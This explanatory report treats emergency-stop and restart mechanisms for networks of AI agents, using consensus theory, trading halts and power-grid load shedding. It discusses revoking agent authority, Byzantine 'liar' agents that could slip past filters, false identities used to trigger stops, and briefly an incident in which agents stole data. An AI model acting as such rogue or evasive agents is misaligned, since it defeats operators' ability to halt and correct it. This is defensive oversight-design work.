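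Several results seem to contradict the first half of the claim. *The Synchronization Power (Consensus Number) of Access-Control Objects* (Frey, Gestin and Raynal, 2023) shows that a list of permitted users requires no synchronization, while a list of banned users requires consensus among some of the participants, even though banning someone looks like a one-way stop. The reason is the strength of the ban these papers want. *Auditable Shared Objects* (Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2025) builds a list with an "anti-flickering" property, meaning that once one check has refused a user, no later check may let it in. A broadcast cannot guarantee this, because one service may refuse an agent while another, which has not yet received the order, still admits it.

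Agreement is also necessary when everyone must stop at the same point. Malkhi and colleagues designed their version of Paxos for identical copies of a program that carry out the same numbered list of commands. If the stop is command 50, no copy may ever carry out a command 51, so the copies must reach consensus that the stop is number 50. Seven operators that keep a common ledger of trades would need the same kind of consensus.

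Most agent networks can't achieve a common last action. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a shutdown procedure that records the withdrawal of an agent's authority in a single step at one ledger. Each service the agent uses must then install its own barrier. Until it does, actions the agent started while it had valid authority can still go through, so the shutdown isn't complete until every registered service has proved that its barrier is up. The operators also need a rule for which actions count in the meantime. *GUARDTs* (2026), on access control for data that many parties copy and edit, similarly concludes that without a single agreed order of events, a withdrawal of access needs special rules for whatever happens at the same time.

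The second half of the claim is also too strong. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (2019) shows that digital payments don't require consensus if each account has one owner, because only that owner determines the order of its payments. If k owners share an account, those k have to agree. Similarly, if only A may lift a stop that A ordered, A can number its orders and the others can follow the latest without a vote. But broadcast guarantees delivery only if the sender works correctly, so a stop could last forever if A fails. Sharing the power to restart among several operators avoids that, but those operators then have to agree.

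Broadcast is enough for a stop if the operators can tolerate a period in which only some of them have stopped. A restart needs agreement among those who share the power to order it, a group that may be much smaller than the whole network.

### Reaching 10,000 agents

Seven operators can easily message one another directly, but the number of messages grows quickly with the size of the group. *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (2026) cites a proof that, in the worst case, any reliable broadcast without random choices needs a number of messages proportional to the square of the number of participants. Bracha's procedure would take about 200 million messages for 10,000 agents.

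Gossip requires far fewer messages. Each round, every agent that holds the certificate passes it to a few others chosen at random. Suppose each agent contacts three others. The number of informed agents roughly quadruples each round at first, from one to about 250 after four rounds. Growth slows as more messages go to agents that already have the certificate. About 3,300 agents have it after six rounds and 9,700 after eight. From then on, each round reaches about 95% of the agents that still lack it. After 12 rounds, the chance that at least one agent still lacks the certificate is about 0.2%.

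At one second per round, the stop takes 12 seconds and about 155,000 messages. If a third of the agents refuse to pass it on, the estimate rises to 15 rounds. Liars can't do much more than refuse, because every recipient checks the signatures. But the estimate assumes that agents can choose from the full list of members. If an agent knows only a few others and all of them refuse to pass the stop on, it will never receive it.

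A broken network is harder to deal with than silent members. Suppose the network splits into two groups that cannot reach each other, one with A, B, C and D and the other with E, F and G. If a stop needs three signatures, either group can stop itself, though the other will not find out until the connection returns. If it needs five, neither group can stop. An operator cut off from all the others receives no certificate, so its agents stop only if their permission expires without renewal.

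Restarts should require five signatures. In the worst split, the honest operators are divided three and two, and the two liars can talk to both sides. One side can then gather five signatures and the other four. If four were enough, both sides could issue restart orders, on different terms. If the rule is five, at most one side can restart, and in many splits neither can. This limit is not specific to one procedure. Hellerstein proves that only monotonic systems can keep all their permitted results both available and consistent during a split, using a sense of "monotonic" that he extends to cases with several permitted outcomes.

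### Members who are not who they seem

All of these thresholds assume a fixed list of members and fail if anyone can join under any number of names. Five honest operators can tolerate two liars, but a third breaks the guarantee. Three false members could also sign a three-signature stop certificate by themselves. Raising k, the number of signatures required, does not help because the attacker can enroll more false members.

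Agents make this problem worse because they are easy to create. At least 19 agents published signing keys during the July incident, and all of them belonged to OpenAI. A rule that any three agents could order a stop would have let one company's agents stop everybody else's. It is safer to count operators and have somebody verify who they are, which is feasible on a marketplace with a membership agreement but not in an open environment.

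When nobody can vet the members, some systems weight votes by stake, the amount of money each participant has in the system. *Permissionless and Asynchronous Asset Transfer* (2021) describes a payment system that anyone may join, which uses weighted quorums instead of a head count. A participant therefore gains no voting weight by registering under many false names. But a company's wealth is a poor guide to whether it should be able to stop everyone else's agents, and an agent network may have no common currency for holding stake.

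Verifying companies does not stop them from failing together. If three of the seven companies use the same faulty AI model as a monitor, the group has one more faulty member than it can tolerate.

### When the participants are language models

The proofs are about programs that follow a procedure exactly. Researchers have recently tested whether language models can agree when given only plain-language instructions.

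*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on a number. The agents had no stake in which number won. Each round they saw one another's proposals and reasons, and the game ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. In 600 runs with no liars, the agents reached valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. The rate was 67.4% for the larger of the two models and 15.8% for the smaller. Small groups did better than large ones.

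Just warning the agents about possible liars lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Real liars made agreement rarer still, even though they had to send everyone the same message, unlike A in the example above. They seldom led the group to a wrong value. Mostly the agents ran out of time, which in a vote on a stop would have meant a missed stop.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, also found that fifteen honest agents often failed to agree, even with so few liars that a correct procedure would have guaranteed agreement. With two liars, at one common setting of the model, they agreed in 1 of 10 trials. The researchers then added ordinary code to discard the highest and lowest proposals, as many from each end as there were liars, before passing the rest to the model. Agreement rose to 10 of 10. It stayed there when the code was set for six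 liars but there were four, two or none, which is helpful because operators will rarely know the true number. However, the liars in these trials pushed toward extreme values, and Anand and Pappas point out that subtler ones could evade the filter.

The filter is closely related to the stop certificate. With seven yes-or-no votes and two possible liars, the filter would sort the votes, drop two from each end, and leave three. At least one of the three is a yes if three operators voted yes, and all three are if five did. Three and five are also the lower and upper limits on k in the stop certificate.

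Other designs leave more of the judgment to the models. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), some agents write answers and others score them independently, which avoids the delays that a series of malicious leaders can cause. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent rates the messages it receives instead of trusting the sender's stated confidence, since a liar can claim to be certain. Both designs aim to improve a group's answers rather than to carry out an order that everyone must obey.

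The models tested by Berdoz and colleagues and by Anand and Pappas have between 3 and 14 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how the leading models would behave. A stop system can avoid this question by having ordinary software count the five signatures and cut off the agent. A model may still judge whether something looks dangerous enough for its operator to sign.

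## Trading halts on United States stock markets

United States stock exchanges can stop trading together without holding a vote because they have agreed in advance on what triggers a halt, who announces it and how long it lasts. They need a joint rule because the same stocks trade on many venues at once. If only one exchange halted trading, orders would move to the others.

### The rules in force

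The market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, depends on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of large US companies. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), from the New York Stock Exchange, gives three levels, each measured from the previous day's close:

| Level | Fall in the index | Halt if reached before 3:25 p.m. | Halt if reached later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | At least 15 minutes | None |
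| 2 | 13% | At least 15 minutes | None |
| 3 | 20% | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, so after a halt at a 7% decline, trading does not halt again unless the decline reaches 13%.

Regulators reached these numbers by trial and error. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, recounts the history in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the current rule permanent. The first version, adopted after the crash of October 1987, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, then about 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, but the first halt, in October 1997, still came after a fall of about 4.5%, which the industry thought too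 small to justify stopping trading. The rule has used percentages since 1998.

The market-wide circuit breaker was still in force in 2026. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced an industry-wide test for Saturday, April 11. Certain trading firms must take part in at least one test a year and then attest that they can, or tried to, receive the halt and resume messages and send orders normally once trading restarts.

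Single stocks have their own limits. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that each stock has a price band around its average price over the preceding five minutes. If the price crosses the band, the stock enters a "limit state", which can lead to a trading pause.

Each stock also has a listing exchange, and when that exchange halts trading in the stock, the others must halt too. Halt messages go out through the securities information processors, central services that distribute price data from all exchanges, and some venues get the message later than others. Under a 2025 rule at NYSE Texas, summarized by the regulation tracker PRIA, a halt starts when the listing exchange declares it, even if the notice is late, and the exchange can review trades made after that moment. Options exchanges likewise cancel any trade made after a market-wide halt begins. The exchanges have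 thus decided how to treat trades made between the order to stop and the actual stop, and any network without a common last action has to decide how to treat actions taken in that interval.

The listing exchange also controls the restart, and no vote is needed. PRIA's *NYSE Tweaks Trading Halt Rules for Smoother Market Data* describes a rule under which NYSE, when it trades a stock listed elsewhere, waits to resume trading until the listing exchange has ended the halt and the first new price band has arrived.

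### May 6, 2010: a halt in one part of the market

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within minutes. The first threshold for a market-wide trading halt was then 10%, so only parts of the market paused.

The plunge began in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The most heavily traded stock future, the E-mini, follows the S&P 500 and trades at CME, an exchange in Chicago. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the final report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts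 and resold them, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

By 2:45 p.m. the high-speed traders were mostly trading contracts with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Buy orders from everyone else had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level.

At 2:45:28, CME's system automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The system does this when the next batch of stop-loss orders would push the price more than six points, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Stop-loss orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and according to testimony by CME Group it rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

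The pause gave buyers time to return, although the seller's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m. The timing suggests that even five seconds can help when most of the traders are programs, but one episode cannot prove that the price would otherwise have kept falling.

The pause covered only futures, and the worst disruption in many individual stocks came after it. As prices fell, many trading firms' systems paused automatically, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or a disaster had happened that they had not heard about. Each firm had good reason to pause, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders met only "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms posted because the rules required them to quote. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

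Operators of AI agents could cause the same problem. If each one pauses its agents whenever a marketplace looks abnormal, the agents still running may find only bad offers.

NYSE added a partial halt of its own. When a stock's price moved too quickly, NYSE slowed trading in it and waited for more orders, while other exchanges carried on as normal. The CFTC and SEC reported that some thought the slowdown had worsened the crash by diverting sell orders to exchanges with few buyers, while others thought it had attracted buyers to NYSE. Euromoney's *FX comment* took the first view. But Kulchania (2013), in *The Flash Crash*, found that NYSE's share of trades rose during the crash, which does not fit well with orders generally leaving NYSE. Because that share is an average, orders could still have left NYSE in the particular stocks it had slowed.

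A second link between exchanges broke at about the same time. Exchanges normally have to send an order to whichever exchange has the best price, but they may bypass one that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Shortly before 2:40 p.m., two exchanges began bypassing NYSE Arca, the listing exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks). These funds made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. The regulators treated the connection between the bypassing and these falls as a hypothesis. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers suggestive evidence of a wider breakdown in the links between markets. Traders who buy where a price is low and sell where it is high normally keep prices in line across markets. When they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one venue.

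In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 stock on all US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The price bands that came later also block trades at prices outside the band while allowing others to continue. But even a halt on every exchange covers only the stock concerned. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a study of the 2010 program, documents effects on related stocks that were still trading.

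### August 24, 2015: too many separate halts

A sharp drop at the market open on August 24, 2015, severely tested the price bands. There were 1,278 single-stock halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of more than three halts each.

A fund's value depends on the stocks it holds. Nearly half of those stocks did not begin trading on NYSE at the open because of the exchange's own safeguards, so traders had to price the funds without knowing what their holdings were worth. Missing prices cannot fully explain the funds' price swings, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly even though all of those stocks had opened on time. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt.

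Trading in some funds halted, resumed, and halted again after prices fell further. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, the head of the brokerage Convergex, blamed the reopenings and claimed that market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had often stayed out of them. A halt that ends on a timer can end before buyers have returned.

The episode also led the company that calculates the S&P 500 to begin using prices from all exchanges. NYSE believes this helped the index reflect the market accurately before the halts of March 2020.

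### March 2020: the whole market stops four times

The current thresholds first triggered trading halts during the COVID-19 crash, on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. All four were Level 1 halts, and the one on March 16 came one second after the market opened.

The halts worked well but were not instantaneous, even though the exchanges rehearse them and have a legal duty to carry them out. As the index's fall approached 7%, NYSE opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses, and kept it open until trading had resumed. Trading stopped promptly in more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 series of options. Over the four days, about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. About 4,400 futures and options on futures also traded in the minute after a halt began.

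It is much less certain that the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group, in which the exchanges studied their own mechanism, concluded that they appeared to. The SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at or just after the open, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with, and prices usually settle as the morning goes on anyway. The SEC did agree that the halts had not visibly harmed the market.

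### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt may also make one more likely. If traders expect the market to close, some will hurry to sell first, and this pushes the price toward the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how it can arise even when all traders behave rationally given their beliefs. The model, set out in an early draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), has two groups of investors, one more optimistic about the stock than the other. While the market is open, the price is roughly an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. Optimists borrow money to hold more shares, which is safe enough as long as they can sell quickly when bad news comes.

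Optimists can't sell once the market closes, so they have to pay off their loans before then. Pessimists have to be willing to hold the shares that optimists sell, so the price at the closure depends only on what pessimists think the stock is worth. Optimists foresee this and start selling earlier.

Suppose optimists value a share at $110 and pessimists value it at $90. If pessimists have 10% of the wealth, the share trades at about $108 in an open market, and a closure would lower the price to $90. If they have half the wealth, a closure would lower the price from about $100 to $90. The drop is therefore larger when pessimists have a small share of the wealth, which surprised the researchers.

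In the model, the threshold has no effect when the price is far from it and matters more as the price approaches. Regulators who choose a threshold using price data from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will trigger. An important limit for the American case is that the model's market stays closed until the end of the trading period, while a Level 1 or 2 halt lasts about 15 minutes and should give traders less reason to panic.

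The researchers tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school. As the market came closer to a threshold, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. The swings also grew faster near the threshold. This fits the model, but bad news alone could produce much of the same pattern, since it makes prices swing more and pushes the market closer to the threshold.

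The working group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index kept falling after each halt in March 2020, to a different low each time, which suggested that the thresholds had no special pull. That is a weak argument, because the effect is supposed to pull prices toward a threshold before a halt. March 11 is more relevant because the index fell 6.07% and then turned back without reaching 7%, though one such day doesn't settle much either.

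### China's four-day experiment

In January 2016, after a turbulent year, China's regulator introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index had fallen 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On January 4, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached both thresholds, the second one seven minutes after trading reopened. On January 7 it reached both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

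The two thresholds were very close together. Once trading reopened at around 5%, anyone who needed to sell knew that a fall of two more points would lock them in until the next day. The American halt of October 1997 had a similar gap and ended in the same way:

| Episode | First halt | Next threshold | After reopening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, October 27, 1997 | 4.5% | 7.2% | Reached in 24 minutes |
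| China, January 4, 2016 | 5% | 7% | Reached in 7 minutes |
| United States, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | Not reached on any of the four days |

On the four days in March 2020, the index fell by as much as 8.0%, 9.6%, 12.2% and 9.8%. If the second threshold had been at 9%, the index would have crossed it on three of those days, even if no trader had rushed to sell. A narrow gap between thresholds can therefore cause a second halt without any magnet effect, and it is impossible to tell from China's two days how much of the fall came from the rush to sell. Still, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed the discovery of accurate prices. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines stocks that had their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure,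 the magnet effect of those ceilings grew sixfold when the index was near its own threshold, but the study covered only a small group of stocks.

Chen advises setting wide thresholds where prices normally move a lot, and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone. He saw no obvious signs of a breakdown in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a trigger based on volatility, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

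In 2016 an advisory subcommittee, citing the Chinese evidence, suggested raising the first US threshold to 10%, but the SEC kept it at 7%. The S&P 500 fell that far within a day only 16 times between 1962 and the working group's study, so the US circuit breaker seldom interrupts ordinary trading.

### Reopening, and undoing trades

When a halt ends, exchanges restart trading with an auction. During the halt, the listing exchange keeps collecting orders, and traders may cancel existing ones. The exchange then looks for a single price at which to match buyers with sellers. On NYSE Arca, this price must fall within set limits. If it doesn't, the exchange waits five minutes, widens the limits and tries again, so a halt can outlast its 15 minutes. In March 2020, every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, and everything else within 30.

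Since October 2020, E-mini futures have resumed trading five minutes before stocks after a halt, which gives traders an idea of the market's value before the auctions begin. Futures also have their own, smaller circuit breakers. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a move of more than 3.5% within an hour pauses overnight trading in S&P 500 futures for two minutes.

A halt doesn't undo earlier trades. After the market closed on May 6, 2010, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades, many of them placed for ordinary investors, in over 300 securities.

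Because of the cut-off, people who sold at similar prices had very different outcomes. Suppose a stock traded at $40 at 2:40 p.m. and soon returned to that price. If someone sold a share at $15, which was 62.5% below the earlier price, the exchange cancelled the trade and the seller got the share back. Someone who sold at $17, or 57.5% below, lost $23 because the exchange let the trade stand.

Cancelling trades could hurt buyers too. A firm might buy a share at $15 and resell it at $20, expecting a $5 profit. If the exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale, the firm has to deliver a share it no longer owns, and if it buys one at $40, it loses $20. Firms knew about this risk during the crash, and the regulators found that uncertainty over which trades would stand made firms less willing to trade. An unpredictable rollback can therefore drive away buyers who might have ended the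 crash. In September 2010 the SEC approved more objective rules for cancelling trades.

Exchanges can reverse trades because they keep the trade records and have authority over their members. Reversing transactions on a shared ledger that nobody controls is harder.

### What an agent marketplace could copy

With a public, measurable trigger, participants don't have to argue during a crisis about whether to stop. The halt is also harder to abuse, because nobody can stop the market merely by claiming an emergency. However, someone has to calculate the index and send its value to everyone, whereas equipment on a power grid can react to its own measurements. Although the company that calculates the S&P 500 does so at three separate data centers, the SEC's 2022 order still described the index as a single point of failure.

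Agent networks have no obvious equivalent of the stock index that triggers market-wide trading halts. A marketplace could track the total value of new commitments or the share of payments that fail. A circuit breaker based on such aggregate measures would detect a runaway buying spree, but not an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents stole data and traded nothing.

When a halt has a fixed duration, participants don't have to agree on when to restart. The right length depends on who needs the time. Five seconds was enough for trading programs in 2010, but an operator whose staff must find out why an agent is misbehaving may need 15 minutes or several hours. The timer can run out before anyone has fixed the problem, so the marketplace needs a further threshold at which only people can reopen it.

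The legal duty to comply is the hardest part of trading halts to copy in agent networks. Stock exchanges must enforce their halt rules under SEC supervision. An agent marketplace can bind only its own members, by contract, so agents could take their business elsewhere during a halt. Some believe traders did this when the NYSE slowed trading in 2010.

The marketplace circuit breakers that Reid and colleagues describe could have tiers, as the stock market's do. For example, when new commitments reach three times their usual hourly value, the marketplace might delay each one by a minute. At six times, it could pause new commitments for 15 minutes, and at ten times it could close until the operators' staff had reviewed what happened. These multiples are illustrative, but given China's experience, the gaps between them should probably be wide. The marketplace should also let agents cancel offers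 and reduce their commitments during a pause. In the model, traders rush to sell because a halt will trap them, so agents that can still withdraw have less reason to hurry.

Reid and colleagues advise hiding some thresholds, which gives agents no exact target to race toward. But other marketplaces can't join a halt if they don't know what triggers it, and outsiders can't check that the operator applied its rule fairly. One compromise would be to publish the thresholds for pausing or closing the whole marketplace and hide those for slowing a single agent.

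## Automatic load shedding on power grids

When customers use more electricity than generators supply, devices across a power grid detect the shortage and disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their power. Engineers call this load shedding, "load" being the power that customers draw. Each device takes its own measurement, so no one has to send a message, and load shedding does not need a central index the way a trading halt does.

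### A signal that is the same everywhere

The devices measure the frequency of the grid's alternating current, which is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Large generators spin in step with this current. If they deliver more power than they receive from steam, water or gas, the difference comes from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

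Generators on a connected grid stay synchronized, so when a power station is lost, the frequency falls almost equally everywhere. A relay is a device that measures the frequency and opens a switch if the frequency drops below a set level. A relay in Portugal can therefore react to the loss of a power station in Poland without any information about what failed or where.

### Why nobody has time to ask

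How fast the frequency falls depends on the size of the shortage and on how much energy the spinning machines hold. Engineers express that energy as H, the number of seconds for which it could supply the machines' full rated output. The swing equation then gives the speed of the fall:

rate = f₀ × deficit / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and the deficit is the shortage as a fraction of rated output. Suppose H is 4 seconds and the shortage is 10%. The machines then store four seconds' worth of rated output, and each second the shortage drains a tenth of a second's worth, or 2.5% of the stored energy. A machine's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so losing 2.5% of the energy slows it by about 1.25%. On a 50 Hz grid, the frequency therefore falls by 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing else responds, it reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds and 48 Hz in 3.2 seconds.

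When a grid's frequency falls, power stations normally raise their output automatically, and this often ends the fall before any relay acts. Load shedding is for shortages that these reserves can't cover.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), the European code for grid emergencies, includes a procedure for coordinating action during one. The transmission company, which runs the high-voltage grid, explains the problem to the others involved and proposes what each should do. It collects their views, makes a final proposal and sets a deadline for objections. If anyone refuses, it refers the matter to a public authority. A 30-second phone call would take about 19 times as long as the fall in grid frequency to 49 Hz.

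Under the code, transmission companies therefore consult regulators, neighbors and large users in advance, when they design their defense plans. In an emergency, the relays act automatically, with no intentional delay. The code also covers some slower emergencies. To protect staff or equipment in exceptional circumstances, a company may disconnect a cross-border line without coordinating with its neighbors, but it must send them and the regulator a report within 30 days.

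### Cutting off customers in stages

If every relay had the same setting, a small shortage would black out everyone. The European code instead spreads the relays over a range of frequencies:

| Grid | First required stage | Total by the last required stage | Minimum number of stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continental Europe | 5% of load at 49 Hz | 45% at 48 Hz | 6 |
| Nordic countries | 5% at 48.7–48.8 Hz | 30% at 48 Hz | 2 |
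| Great Britain | 5% at 48.8 Hz | 50% at 48 Hz | 4 |
| Ireland | 6% at 48.85 Hz | 60% at 48.5 Hz | 6 |

*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, describes staged load shedding as universal. North American grids use it with thresholds below 60 Hz.

Suppose a continental European company cuts 5% of load at 49 Hz and another 8% at each further drop of 0.2 Hz. With the 10% shortage above, the first stage acts after 1.6 seconds. It halves the shortage, so the frequency falls half as fast and takes another 0.64 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz. The second stage then cuts 8%, supply exceeds demand by about 3%, and the frequency starts to recover. The grid has lost 13% of its load in just over two seconds (ignoring the time that switches take to open), and the other four stages never act. Nobody had to calculate the shortage, because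 the relays cut more load only while the frequency kept falling.

The stages also set an order of priority. Before any ordinary customer loses power, storage plants that are charging must switch to supplying the grid or disconnect. In Portugal, the order began with pumping stations, followed by customers who had agreed to interruptions, according to INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute. The code also provides special conditions for disconnecting and reconnecting high-priority users. Unless national law defines these users, a regulator or another designated authority must approve the list of them or the principles for choosing them, so that questions such as whether a hospital has priority over a factory are settled before an emergency.

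In practice the selection is fairly crude, because a relay usually disconnects a whole local line. If the houses on that line have solar panels, this removes some generation as well, and if they are producing more than they use, it makes the shortage worse. EPRI reports that over the past five years, shedding schemes around the world have tended to disconnect less load than expected in major emergencies. Some grid companies have responded by monitoring how much load each stage would cut at any given moment.

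### November 4, 2006: a grid in three pieces

On November 4, 2006, high-voltage lines in northern Germany began to disconnect, and the failure spread until the continental grid had split into three islands, areas that still had power but were disconnected from the rest of the grid. According to the *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association of grid companies that then coordinated the continental grid, the western island had far too little generation, so its frequency dropped severely, and more than 15 million households lost power.

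Load shedding and reserve generation soon restored the normal frequency in the west and in the south-east, which was also short of power. The relays needed no information about the split, since each one measured the frequency of whichever island it was in.

The north-east instead had too much generation and too high a frequency. Wind turbines there reconnected automatically and added more power, and grid companies had too little control over generation to prevent it. UCTE concluded that this made conditions worse, and the trade magazine Modern Power Systems notes that it kept the frequency high for a long time.

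A turbine could safely disconnect by itself, but whether it could safely reconnect depended on the state of its island and on what other turbines were doing. Under the current code, large plants that a transmission company disconnects must stay off until they receive further instructions.

### April 28, 2025: the wrong kind of emergency

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all power even though load shedding worked as designed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the blackout affected more than 50 million people. The official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, found that the collapse began with high voltage, which load shedding cannot correct.

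Voltage differs from place to place, unlike frequency. Grid companies hold it down with equipment that absorbs reactive power, which flows back and forth between devices without doing useful work. Generators can absorb it too. That morning, the Spanish and French grid companies had calmed two episodes of unstable power swings, but their measures, such as reducing exports and reconnecting lines, also raised the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose further.

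Generators disconnect when the voltage gets high enough to damage their equipment. A disconnected generator no longer absorbs reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the generators that remained. The briefing for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnect near Granada |
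| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW start to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The cascade removed about 2.5 gigawatts of generation, including smaller plants, before the two countries lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid. That is about 8% of the 31.5 gigawatts of load they then lost, based on the totals in Digital Substation. A scheme built to shed 45% of load when frequency falls could have covered an ordinary generation shortage of that size.

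The relays respond to frequency, so they could not react to the underlying problem, a voltage rise that began more than a minute before the frequency fell. By then the collapse was too fast for load shedding to stop it. INESC TEC found that the frequency in Portugal fell by more than 1.5 Hz per second. At that rate, it would pass through every required load-shedding stage in under 0.7 seconds. ENTSO-E's briefing describes load shedding as "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature".

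Shedding may even have made the voltage problem worse. The mechanism is well understood. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, so cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage. EPRI warns that shedding can speed up a collapse on a grid with poor voltage control, though it gives this as a general principle rather than a finding about April 28. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review.

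The investigators' simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The swing equation suggests that more spinning machines would have slowed the fall in frequency, but in the simulations Spain and Portugal lost step with the rest of Europe even with more of them. At 12:32 Spain was using about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time. The investigators recommend automating the switching.

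Some generator disconnections were false stops. Investigators found that protection at some plants tripped at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. These settings protected each owner's equipment but disconnected generators that the grid needed to keep its voltage down.

Cutting off a customer during a shortage brings the frequency back toward normal, so other relays are less likely to trip. On April 28, generators that disconnected pushed the voltage further from normal, which caused more generators to disconnect. A local trigger is therefore dangerous if each shutdown moves the measured value further from normal, even when every device works correctly.

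### Separating and rejoining the grid

Splitting off the affected area did protect the rest of Europe, which saw no significant disturbance once the lines to France had disconnected. However, an area that is split off, called an island, has to balance its own supply and demand immediately. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an area that became an island after a broken wire and an unexpected loss of generation. The shortage was too large for load shedding to correct, and the island collapsed immediately.

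Grid companies restore power in stages, either from a neighboring grid that still works or from power stations that can start without outside electricity. In the second method, a station energizes a small, isolated part of the grid, called an island, and the company adds customers and generators in blocks that the island can absorb. Companies grow several islands at the same time and join them once they are stable enough.

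Under the European code, each island has one company as its frequency leader. By default, this is the company whose area counteracts frequency changes most strongly, but the companies may agree on another. The other companies first suspend their own manual use of reserves so that they don't work against the leader. Before two islands join, another leader checks that their frequencies and voltages match closely enough. Local distribution companies reconnect only as much load as the transmission company tells them to.

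Spain and Portugal used both methods in 2025. Several attempts to restart from local power stations failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbors. *Future-Proofing GB's Power System*, by Great Britain's grid operator, NESO, reports that half of demand was back by 10 p.m. The Portuguese grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and the Spanish transmission grid at about 4 a.m.

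After a collapse that took about 90 seconds and needed no messages, the restart took more than 15 hours and depended on people being able to reach one another. Telephone failures at local grid companies and power stations slowed the restart, as did solar plants that nobody could control. Since December 2022, the European code had required the companies named in restoration plans to keep voice links working for at least 24 hours without outside power.

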